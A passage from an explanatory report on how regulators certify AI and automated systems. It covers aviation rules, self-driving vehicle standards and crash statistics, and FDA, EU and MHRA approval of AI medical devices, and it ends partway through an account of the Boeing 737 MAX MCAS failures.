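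The proposal will have little effect until a second one connects it to the existing rules for aircraft, airports and air traffic control. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) said EASA would issue the second proposal in 2026, but as of September it had not. In June 2026, EASA also released a draft of its latest guidance paper on AI, which has no legal force but for the first time covers systems that act with little or no human supervision.

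EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it would at first limit how critical an AI system's function may be and would not let safety-related systems keep learning in operation. Developers would retrain a model on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled change. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and that "black box" systems, whose reasoning nobody can follow, are unsuitable. Taken literally, the second demand would exclude most neural networks from safety functions, including some that could warn pilots of a danger they had missed. EASA instead asks for as much explanation as the situation requires.

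The detailed engineering guidance will come from a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. Its draft, ARP6983/ED-324, does for trained models roughly what DO-178C does for ordinary software. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) expects regulators to accept it as a way to comply with the coming rules. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the two bodies to the FAA, the first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed. It also goes no higher than level C, so nobody could use it for a model whose failure might be hazardous or catastrophic.

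That limit gives manufacturers a reason to guard the network with an independent conventional system. The standard doesn't apply if a failure of the network alone could destroy the aircraft, but the network's failure may count as less serious if the other system would prevent the disaster. MAA (2025), from the British military aviation regulator, similarly notes that design choices can make the AI part less critical. It also recommends that early projects use fixed models in a defined operating domain.

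The committee's slides don't resolve an old disagreement over whether a model that makes errors is faulty. They describe a model in service as software, which is either correct or not, but they also define safety in machine learning as performing above a threshold with an accepted level of error. A model with a 10 percent miss rate is faulty under the first view, but under the second it may meet the braking system's requirements. The first ballot on the draft standard drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but in August Christensen and colleagues still described the standard as forthcoming.

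The US FAA's 2024 AI roadmap sets out principles but is not a regulation. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use, and applies its principles for certifying aircraft to learned AI. It also recommends introducing AI in small steps and advises against describing AI as if it were a person.

Regulators don't appear to have approved any machine-learning component for a flight-critical role in an airliner. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes AI as supporting airlines' decisions but not yet going beyond that. Researchers have shown that a network for reading runway signs can fit conventional development rules up to level C, though this didn't amount to approval. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals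 before 2035 for systems that share decisions with people, and none until 2050 for systems that people cannot override. A more capable model doesn't by itself give regulators a better way to check it, so rapid progress in AI won't necessarily bring those dates forward.

### Standards and rules for automated vehicles

Driverless taxis, by contrast, began carrying passengers before most of the rules for them were complete. Engineers rely mainly on three voluntary standards in addition to ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronics.

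ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken. Engineers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They reduce the known hazards by improving the design or restricting where the car may drive, and search for unknown ones through simulation and road tests. The shuttle's fog problem is an unknown hazard until somebody tests both sensors in fog together. The manufacturer sets the criterion for acceptable remaining risk and has to justify it. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on AI, such as how to choose training data, analyse a model's errors and monitor it after release.

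UL 4600 requires the developer to produce a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. The standard lists many topics the argument must address but sets no minimum mileage or maximum crash rate. Developers must also keep checking their claims once the vehicle is on the road. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a safety case that assumes a car stays at least one metre away from pedestrians. A single car that often gets closer may have dirty sensors, but if the whole fleet does, the safety case is wrong, and the company can find this out before anybody is hurt.

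A safety case suits a technology that changes too fast for fixed tests, and it requires the company to write down what it is relying on. Its weakness is that the company writes the argument itself, and a regulator needs considerable expertise to find what is missing.

Governments are now building safety cases into law. Under the UN's draft regulation on automated driving systems, authorities would audit how a company manages safety, review its safety case and test the vehicle on tracks and roads. The company would also have to report problems after approval. The draft's benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act sets a similar standard. Before a vehicle can count as self-driving under the Act, the government must authorise it and a company must accept responsibility for how it drives. While the vehicle is driving itself, the person in the driver's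 seat can't be prosecuted for most driving offences.

The United States has no federal test of how well an automated vehicle drives. Companies certify that the vehicle meets the ordinary standards for features such as brakes and lights. A vehicle without a steering wheel may need an exemption, which NHTSA can grant for up to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer. States decide who may operate on their roads. California requires separate permits for testing and for commercial service, while Texas passed a law in 2025 that authorises companies largely based on their own statements.

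| Rule or standard | Force | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Published in December 2024 as a preliminary specification |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Third edition published in 2023 |
| UN Regulation 157 (automated lane keeping) | Binding in countries that apply it | In force since 2021 |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Binding in countries that apply it, once in force | Draft completed in January 2026, with a vote scheduled for that June |
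| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | Binding | Adopted in 2022, with a cap of 1,500 vehicles per type a year |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Binding | Passed, with full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 |
| US federal crash reporting order | Binding | In force since 2021, amended in 2025 |

### What the crash figures compare

The best evidence that a safe vehicle can contain imperfect AI comes from Waymo, which has published by far the largest record of any American operator. Over more than 220 million driverless miles, its vehicles had 94 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, a difference too large to be luck. If human drivers would have had 50 such crashes over that distance and Waymo had 3, Waymo's true average could be anywhere from about 1 to 9, so the real reduction would still be at least 82 percent.

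The choice of human drivers for the comparison matters more. Waymo uses police crash records and mileage estimates for the areas where it operates, adjusted to match the streets its cars use most. These records include bad drivers and old cars, so they show how Waymo compares with the traffic it replaces. That comparison matters most for public health, but it doesn't show whether Waymo meets Britain's stricter standard.

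Insurance claims provide a partial check. In 2024, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. The driverless cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims. The reductions were 86 and 90 percent against the newest human-driven cars, so modern safety equipment explains little of the difference. However, the injury figures rest on only two claims against the driverless cars, and Waymo took part in the analysis.

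Outsiders can't repeat these comparisons for every company, because NHTSA's order requires operators to report crashes but not the miles they drive. Waymo's mileage total also combines many software versions and includes few miles in the kinds of road and weather conditions it has avoided.

How far a good operating record can support a forecast depends on what engineers knew beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a statistical result for a developer who is already 95 percent confident that a system has no faults. If the system then runs for n hours without failure, the developer can expect about 10n more hours without one. A company could therefore start with a small fleet and use each year's experience to justify a larger one. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to this method when the initial confidence comes only from tests and accumulated mileage. Bloomfield and Rushby agree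 that the method has to start from sound reasons to believe that the system has few or no faults, and they think such reasons are mostly unavailable for AI perception. Waymo's record therefore supports a forecast of similar results on similar roads, but it can't rule out a rare fault shared by the whole fleet.

Crash figures also miss errors that happen not to cause a crash. San Francisco has reported that robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews dozens of times. The closed-lane incidents that led California to bar Waymo from its freeways caused no collisions, so they don't count toward the company's crash rate.

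## How are medical devices approved, and what changes when the device is an AI?

A working medical test still gives some patients the wrong answer. Regulators know this when they approve the test, and the manufacturer publishes its error rates. That makes medicine a closer precedent for AI than aircraft systems or car brakes, since a working brake slows the car every time the driver presses the pedal. The FDA has already authorised about 1,600 devices that contain AI.

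### Three routes to the American market

The FDA divides devices into three classes. Class I covers simple products such as bandages, most of which need no review before sale. Class II covers moderate-risk products, including most software that analyses scans. Class III covers products such as pacemakers, whose failure can kill.

Most class II devices take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. Under the FDA conditions quoted in IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any technological differences must not "raise different questions of safety and effectiveness". Manufacturers of diagnostic software can often meet these conditions by testing it on stored scans, without a clinical trial.

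Like the French railway principle, this comparison carries over whatever standard the older product met. The standard can also fall with each new generation. Suppose reviewers accept a new cancer detector whose detection rate is up to 2 percentage points lower than its predicate's, because a difference that small is hard to measure. After five generations, each compared only with the one before, the newest detector could be 10 points worse than the original. The FDA can prevent this by setting a fixed minimum performance level for a type of device.

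The first device of a new type has no predicate, so if its risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer applies for De Novo classification. The FDA then decides which "special controls", such as particular performance tests, this type of device needs. The device becomes a predicate, and later competitors have to meet the same controls.

Class III devices generally need premarket approval, for which manufacturers normally run clinical trials. The FDA must find "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective, a standard the regulations don't define numerically. A device counts as safe if its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks, and as effective if it produces clinically significant results in a significant portion of patients.

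| Route | Used for | What the manufacturer must show | Share of AI devices on the FDA's list in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Mostly class II | Equivalence to a device already on sale | 96.7% |
| De Novo | New types with low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance, given controls for that type | 2.9% |
| Premarket approval | Class III | Reasonable assurance, normally from clinical trials | 0.4% |

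The pattern has hardly changed since. The consultancy Innolitics counted 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised between April and June 2026, 84 through 510(k) and two through De Novo.

### European classes and independent assessors

The European Union sorts medical devices into four classes by risk: I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers can certify most class I products themselves. For the others, an independent organisation called a "notified body" examines the manufacturer's quality system and technical documents, with closer scrutiny for riskier devices. National authorities appoint and supervise notified bodies, but the manufacturer chooses which one to use and pays its fees.

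European law classifies diagnostic software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious decline in health or unnecessary surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that alerts doctors to a possible stroke is in class II in the United States, where its maker can use the 510(k) route, but it could be in class III in Europe. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for many of these devices.

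Most other developed countries regulate devices similarly to the United States or the EU, according to Aboy and Minssen in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*.

### From hazards to remaining risk

In both systems, manufacturers usually analyse risk with ISO 14971, an international standard under which they set their own criteria for acceptable risk. In 2018 the FDA authorised LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, through De Novo as the first AI system to make a diagnosis by itself. Diabetes can damage the retina's blood vessels and eventually cause blindness. The software examines photographs of the retina and decides whether the patient should see an eye specialist, without a doctor looking at the pictures.

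For a device of this kind, the steps are as follows:

1. **Define the use.** The manufacturer states who the device is for, such as adults with diabetes and no known eye disease, and considers foreseeable misuse, such as testing someone who already has blurred vision.
2. **Identify hazards.** It traces how each could lead to harm. For example, the software misses the disease, the patient doesn't see a specialist, and the patient loses some sight.
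3. **Estimate the risk.** It combines the severity of the harm with its probability.
4. **Evaluate the risk.** It compares the estimate with criteria that it set in advance.
5. **Reduce the risk.** It tries a safer design before protective measures, and protective measures before warnings.
6. **Weigh what remains.** If a risk is still too high and the manufacturer can't practicably reduce it, the medical benefits must outweigh it. The manufacturer also judges all the remaining risks together.
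7. **Keep watching.** It revises the analysis when reports arrive from users.

In the third step, the probability has two parts. Suppose the software misses the disease in 13 of every 1,000 people it tests, and 1 in 50 of the people whose disease it misses loses some sight before the next test. The risk is 0.013 × 0.02, or about 1 in 3,800 per person tested. The manufacturer could reduce it by rejecting blurred photographs automatically or by recommending more frequent tests. Warnings are the last resort because people ignore them, as the operators of the Therac-25 did when it displayed error messages all day.

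If nobody can estimate a probability, as with many software faults, the standard lets the manufacturer judge the risk by severity alone. Probabilities are easier to estimate for a trained model, because it makes enough mistakes for testers to count. Its hazards are harder to identify, though, because nobody can list every kind of picture that might cause an error.

### When a test with known errors is worth approving

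Two numbers describe the accuracy of a diagnostic test. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test identifies, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. In the trial that supported its authorisation, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of about 87 percent and a specificity of about 90 percent.

A patient who receives a positive result wants to know how likely it is to be right. That also depends on prevalence, the share of tested people who have the disease:

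probability that a positive result is right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

For every 1,000 people tested, the same device gives these results:

| Prevalence | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Chance that a positive result is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 209 | 31 | 76 | 73% |
| 10% | 87 | 13 | 90 | 49% |
| 1% | 9 | 1 | 99 | 8% |

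The first row is close to the prevalence in the trial. At 10 percent prevalence, the device is wrong about 103 people in 1,000, and most of its positive results are false alarms. A program that classified everyone as healthy would be wrong about only 100, so its overall accuracy would be slightly higher even though it detected no cases. A single accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to how well a medical device works, as it is for a car's camera.

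Whether 87 percent sensitivity is good enough depends on what happens without the device. Suppose a town has 2,000 people with diabetes, of whom 200 have the eye disease. Half of the 2,000 see a specialist regularly, and the specialist finds 96 of the 100 cases among them. The other half see nobody, so their 100 cases go unnoticed.

| Who uses the device | Cases found | False alarms from the device |
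|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 96 | 0 |
| Everyone, in place of the specialist | 174 | 180 |
| Only people who don't see the specialist | 183 | 90 |

The device is less accurate than the specialist, but it nearly doubles the number of cases found. It does the most good for people who would not otherwise see the specialist. Those who already do would be slightly worse off if they switched, so a regulator could approve the device only for the first group, much as California restricts where a driverless taxi may go.

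The errors are tolerable mainly because later examinations can catch them. A specialist examines the patient after a false alarm and can correct it, and a missed case may be found at the next test. A 13 percent miss rate would be indefensible if the patient had only one chance of a diagnosis and a missed case was fatal. Prevalence also affects whether the errors are tolerable. At 10 percent prevalence, the device causes about one unnecessary examination for each case it finds, but at 1 percent it causes about eleven, which a health service might reasonably decide is too many.

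### The evidence behind 1,600 AI devices

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. The agency compiles the list by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and warns that it is not comprehensive. The list includes 42 devices authorised up to the end of 2015 and 335 authorised in 2025. About three-quarters of AI devices are in radiology. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that a study of authorisations up to December 2025 found none in psychiatry.

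Few of these devices have been tested in trials for their effect on patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time, and 12 had posted results. Three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. Lunde concludes that authorisation has outpaced clinical validation, and partly blames the reliance on predicates.

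The other devices may still have been tested, but for most AI devices the public evidence supports only claims about accuracy, not health. A manufacturer can measure sensitivity and specificity well on stored scans, and a trial that counted deaths would be excessive for software that only sharpens an image. But accuracy on stored scans doesn't show that doctors will act sensibly on the results, or that finding more abnormalities will help patients. If a program finds 10 percent more lung nodules and the extra ones are all harmless, its sensitivity improves while patients get needless biopsies.

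### Changing a model without a new approval

A manufacturer that significantly changes a 510(k) device normally has to apply again. This would be slow for a model retrained several times a year. The FDA therefore lets manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan in the original application. The plan describes the changes they intend to make, how they will test each one, and how the changes could affect risk. If a new version stays within the plan and passes the tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new application.

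The maker of a retinal device, for instance, might plan to retrain its model for a second brand of camera. The plan could require the new version to match the old one's sensitivity and specificity on several thousand photographs the developers had never used. Teaching the model to recognise a different eye disease would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

In effect, the FDA approves the test that future versions must pass instead of approving each version. This addresses much of the complaint that AI changes too quickly to certify, but only if the test remains reliable. Suppose the manufacturer trains ten versions that are all slightly too inaccurate, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will pass. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require new test data for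 each.

The FDA accepted the first plans in 2020, before Congress had expressly authorised them, and issued final guidance for AI in December 2024. The plans are still uncommon. IntuitionLabs cites a count of 295 AI devices cleared in 2025, of which 30 had one.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best example of stronger evidence is a trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. From April 2021 to December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this procedure or screening with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. Because a radiologist still read every mammogram, the trial tested AI and radiologists working together.

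Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026, after following the women for two years:

| | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main measure was the rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings, because these include the ones that screening missed. The researchers aimed to show that AI support would not increase this rate by more than 20 percent. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, with a plausible range from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial therefore achieved its aim, but the reduction was not statistically significant, so the trial did not show that AI support reduces these cancers. Confirming a true reduction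 of 12 percent would take more than a million women, because such cancers are rare.

The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant. AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and treating them earlier may help, but others might never have caused harm. The trial hasn't measured whether fewer women die, and it used one AI system in one country.

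Workload also matters to a health service. In the trial's interim results, AI support cut the number of readings by 44 percent. The trial provides good evidence that radiologists with AI support can do equally well in far fewer hours, which is a substantial benefit.

### The FDA's questions about generative AI

All of this evidence concerns software with a limited set of outputs, whereas a model that writes text can produce any sentence. A US government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a device that uses generative AI. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on how it might evaluate such devices. The paper invites comments but proposes no policy, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The law firm Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly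 Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away.

The paper sorts software functions by how much the software does and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The software's role ranges from giving general information, to recommending an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision or alone. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares these two features to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971.

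The FDA's risk scale only loosely matches the probability that a patient gets wrong advice. Suppose a supervised program gives wrong advice once in 50 cases and the doctor catches four errors out of five. One patient in 250 still gets the wrong advice. An unsupervised program that errs once in 1,000 cases would mislead fewer patients, yet it would rank as riskier. The scale is useful for deciding how much evidence to demand, but it can't replace a measured error rate.

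The FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach to evidence, inspired partly by how doctors qualify. The agency thinks the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for its usual testing (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Manufacturers would instead test the finished product on standard benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical settings. They might run it on past cases, have it work silently alongside doctors, or try it on actors playing patients.

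This has the same weakness as licensing an AI driver with a test designed for people, since a model that passes may lack knowledge that examiners take for granted in a doctor. Clinical confirmation helps if the cases resemble those the product will be used on. Lenz identifies a more basic gap, which is that engineers derive a pass mark from written requirements, but the paper doesn't discuss how manufacturers should write them for a product whose outputs vary.

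Many manufacturers will also build on a general-purpose model from another company, and that company could change the model without asking them. The FDA would evaluate the finished device, not the underlying model. It suggests that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential files for device makers to cite. These files wouldn't prevent unannounced updates, so manufacturers would still need contracts or technical controls that keep the model at the version they tested.

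### More than 500 comments

The paper attracted more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-part risk scale but makes a sound technical objection to general competency. It recommends testing specific tasks instead, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, because passing a competency test could imply that a system has human-like abilities.

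The Chamber's other requests would limit the FDA's discretion. It opposes using the risk scale as an unofficial new set of device classes, or presuming that products for patients are riskier than products for doctors. It argues that risk depends on how the output leads to a medical decision. A tool that prepares questions for a future appointment differs from one that tells a patient to change a dose today. That is true, but a patient is usually less able than a doctor to recognise a bad answer, which gives the FDA a reason to ask for more evidence when no professional checks the output first.

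Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. They argue that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. This complicates the FDA's scale, which treats supervision by a clinician as a safeguard. If clinicians can't reliably evaluate the output, the scale should give less credit for their supervision.

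Some lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over software that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. U.S. states license doctors while the FDA regulates products, so whether an AI counts as a part or an operator also determines whether the federal government or the states regulate it.

### Use before authorisation

The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* is already letting a few companies offer devices before the agency has authorised them. The pilot covers products for common chronic conditions, including diabetes, high blood pressure, back pain and depression. The agency expects to select up to about ten American manufacturers in each of four areas of care. While they take part, the FDA can choose not to enforce the authorisation requirement, and possibly also its rules on informed consent and ethics board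 review.

In return, manufacturers propose a plan for collecting data, reducing risks to patients and regularly reporting harm. The FDA expects them to use these data to apply for authorisation later. The pilot excludes devices that could pose a serious risk, and clinicians must supervise the treatment. Clinics must also get enhanced consent from patients, telling them the device is part of the pilot, according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*, so patients could still be asked for consent even if the FDA waived its own rules.

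Four companies had joined the pilot by 21 August 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. One of them, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy. The pilot is bringing generative AI to patients in psychiatry, where the FDA has little experience of authorising AI. A bad conversation could do serious harm to a depressed patient, so patient safety depends heavily on how the agency interprets its exclusion of serious risks.

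### Hallucinations and omissions in Britain

Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, examined a generative AI product called SmartGuideline in a February 2025 exercise, described in *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*. SmartGuideline answers doctors' questions about treatment by looking up official British guidelines. It cites them and declines to answer if it can't find the information. The developers compared it with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and people reviewed every answer.

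| | SmartGuideline | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 333 | 80 |
| Invented statements that could mislead a clinical decision | 0 | 6 (7.5%) |
| Wrongly said it could not answer | 35 (10.5%) | 0 |

Because these samples are small, the true rates are uncertain. With 95 percent confidence, SmartGuideline's rate of serious inventions could be as high as 0.9 percent, and GPT-4o's could be from about 3 to 16 percent. The difference is still too large to be due to chance. The developers later revised SmartGuideline to reduce its omissions.

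Participants compared this trade-off to the one between sensitivity and specificity, since stricter protection against invented answers makes the program withhold more good ones. Some argued that an omission can be as harmful as an invented answer, though that depends on whether the doctor notices it. A doctor who sees "insufficient information" can check the guideline in a few minutes, but an answer that leaves out a dangerous drug interaction looks complete. The table counts only omissions that the doctor would notice.

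The workshop also discussed answers that are correct but come from the model's general knowledge instead of the approved sources. Such answers are failures by the engineering definition, because the product has gone outside its specified limits. Because they are correct, they could encourage doctors to trust the product on subjects nobody has tested.

Participants thought ISO 14971 was a useful foundation but needed additional guidance for language models. One suggestion was to set a maximum hallucination rate before approval and monitor the actual rate afterwards. This would give regulators a stated limit, which AI usually lacks, although a single percentage would have to distinguish a wrong dose from a wrong page number. Some participants also wanted to rule out unsupervised use wherever an error could have severe consequences.

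### Learner plates and hospital-built models

The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), a set of British recommendations published in September, reports that people want healthcare to catch up with other sectors, but also want reassurance that AI will be introduced responsibly and with clear accountability. Staged authorisation could satisfy both wishes. An AI device would start with limited, supervised use and gain wider permission as evidence accumulated. Britain treats learner drivers in a similar way, allowing them on most public roads before they pass the test, provided they have a qualified driver beside them and red "L" plates to warn others.

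Approving devices in stages, much as learner drivers are licensed, suits AI because every copy of a fixed model adds to the same record. But the driver beside a learner can see the road, whereas a doctor has to read the original notes to find out what an AI summary left out. If checking takes as long as doing the work, busy doctors will check less. Patients would also need to be able to see that the AI's approval is provisional. The regulator would need to decide in advance what evidence would end the provisional stage, or the approval could become permanent because nobody reviewed it.

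Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate regulatory framework for AI models that academic hospitals build and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Under his proposal, these models would be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated.

There is a good technical reason to treat these models differently. A hospital can test a model on its own patients, which reduces the distribution shift that affects a product sold nationwide, and its staff can switch the model off if it starts to fail. But the hospital is developer, tester and customer at once, so an outsider should check its results. The technical reason also no longer applies if the hospital gives the model to another hospital with different patients and equipment.

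### Who carries the risk of early use

One argument for earlier access is that delay leaves disease undetected. If 100,000 people with diabetes never see an eye specialist and 10 percent of them have the disease, the retinal device would find 8,700 cases, which would go undetected during a year spent perfecting the evidence. Another argument is that some problems appear only in real use, however long the earlier tests last. The FDA is asking whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the FDA has endorsed this exchange for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

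The objection to testing a product by monitoring it in ordinary use is that patients carry the risk. People in clinical trials carry risks too, but they normally give informed consent, an ethics board reviews the plan, and a comparison group shows whether the treatment is doing harm. Monitoring may provide none of these protections.

It can also miss harm that is already happening. Suppose an AI therapist causes a serious crisis in 1 patient in 1,000. A pilot with 500 patients would have a 61 percent chance of seeing none. If doctors reported only one crisis in ten, the first report would arrive after an average of 10,000 patients, by which time the product would have harmed ten. Common harms can be just as hard to see. If 10 percent of depressed patients would get worse anyway and the product raised this to 12 percent, 60 patients out of 500 would get worse instead of 50. Without a comparison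 group, their doctors would have no reason to suspect the software.

Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that standards for monitoring are looser than they should be. She thinks vendors are responsible for making sure their products continue to work well, but says this is "not always happening". A company already selling its product has less reason to finish a study that might end those sales, so early permission to sell should expire unless the company delivers the evidence.

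These are strong objections to early use without a proper study, but they don't rule out early use altogether. The Swedish researchers put AI into routine screening while its benefits were still uncertain. They still had a radiologist read every mammogram, checked safety partway through, and compared the results with those of women who had standard screening. A pilot of AI therapy could adapt this design by giving clinics the product on randomly chosen dates and comparing their patients with those at clinics still waiting for it.

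## Has certification before sale prevented harm?

The Swedish mammography trial could measure the effect of AI support because half the women had ordinary screening. Nobody has tested certification that way, since no country would let a randomly chosen half of aircraft designs fly without approval. The evidence on certification comes from accident records, recalls and comparisons between countries. It suggests that checks before sale prevent harm, but the most quoted statistics are poor evidence of this.

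### Why flying became safer

IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) shows how far jets have improved by sorting them into four generations:

| Generation | In service from | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|
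| 1: early jets | 1952 | 2.45 | 1981 |
| 2: better autopilots | 1964 | 1.11 | 2008 |
| 3: electronic displays and terrain warnings | 1980 | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4: computers that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 1988 | 0.04 | 2025 |

Certification accounts for only part of this improvement. Regulators have kept the same one-in-a-billion target since Concorde, so a stricter target can't explain why the fourth generation has a lower accident rate than the third. Airbus attributes the difference to technology, though its own aircraft make 79 percent of fourth-generation flights. Older aircraft also do different work. Of the three fatal accidents Airbus counted in 2025, two involved cargo aircraft more than 30 years old and the third was a collision with an army helicopter.

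One of the largest safety gains came in large part from accident investigation. Crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground became 87 percent rarer between the second and third generations of aircraft, largely because of terrain warnings. The FAA first required these warnings after an airliner hit a Virginia mountain in 1974, and the rule applied to aircraft the agency had certified years earlier.

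Engines improved partly because airlines wanted to save money. From 1985, regulators let twin-engine airliners fly up to two hours from the nearest airport, provided their engines rarely shut down in service. Manufacturers therefore had a commercial reason to make engines more reliable, but airlines still needed a regulator's approval to fly the new routes.

Training and the reporting of mistakes changed too. Ouyang's *Stratospheric safety standards* describes how American pilots can report an unintentional unsafe act without losing their licence. It also recounts that Congress began regulating aviation in 1926, yet 1929 still holds the record for fatal accidents, with 51. Flying was growing quickly, so the record doesn't show that the law failed, and it is hard to judge a single law from a trend in accidents.

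The effect of certification is also hard to isolate because other measures may already have reduced accidents by the time it works well. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by the British government body CDEI, found that certification was consistently among the last safeguards to mature. JATR (2019), a review by aviation authorities from several countries, nevertheless credits FAA certification with a major role in airliners' safety record. That is plausible, but the reviewers were regulators and may have been biased in favor of regulation.

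### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. The FAA had certified the model in March 2017 as a new version of an aircraft it first approved in 1967.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when it was already flying at a steep angle to the air. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose back down by tilting the horizontal tail. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the American accident investigators, describes how Boeing assessed the danger that MCAS might activate by mistake:

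1. Engineers moved the tail in a flight simulator as MCAS would, and pilots responded.
2. Boeing assumed that airline pilots would recognise the movement and counter it immediately, as FAA guidance allowed.
3. It therefore classified the hazard as "major", two classes below catastrophic.
4. In March 2016 it extended MCAS to lower speeds, repeated the simulator assessment and kept the classification.

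The simulator tests left out the fault that later caused the crashes, a sensor reporting far too steep an angle. That fault also sets off a stall warning that shakes the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots in the accidents therefore had to deal with several problems at once instead of the one the test pilots faced.

Because the failure was classified as major, it was allowed to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, so a fleet of 350 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each could have had ten a year without exceeding the limit. The classification also affected the choice of sensors. The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on one. The House Transportation Committee (2020) considers this a breach of long-standing engineering principles and of an FAA requirement. But the ban on relying on a single component applies where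 its failure could cause a catastrophe, and this failure was not classified as catastrophic.

Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the FAA, and the person who led them was also a Boeing vice president. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House transportation committee's Democratic staff accuse Boeing of a lack of transparency and the FAA of "grossly insufficient oversight". They also describe a simulator session where a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result catastrophic.

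On the Lion Air flight in 2018, one sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The pilots countered it each time until the final few, when they didn't fully correct it. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew faced the same fault and landed safely after switching off the motor that moves the tail.

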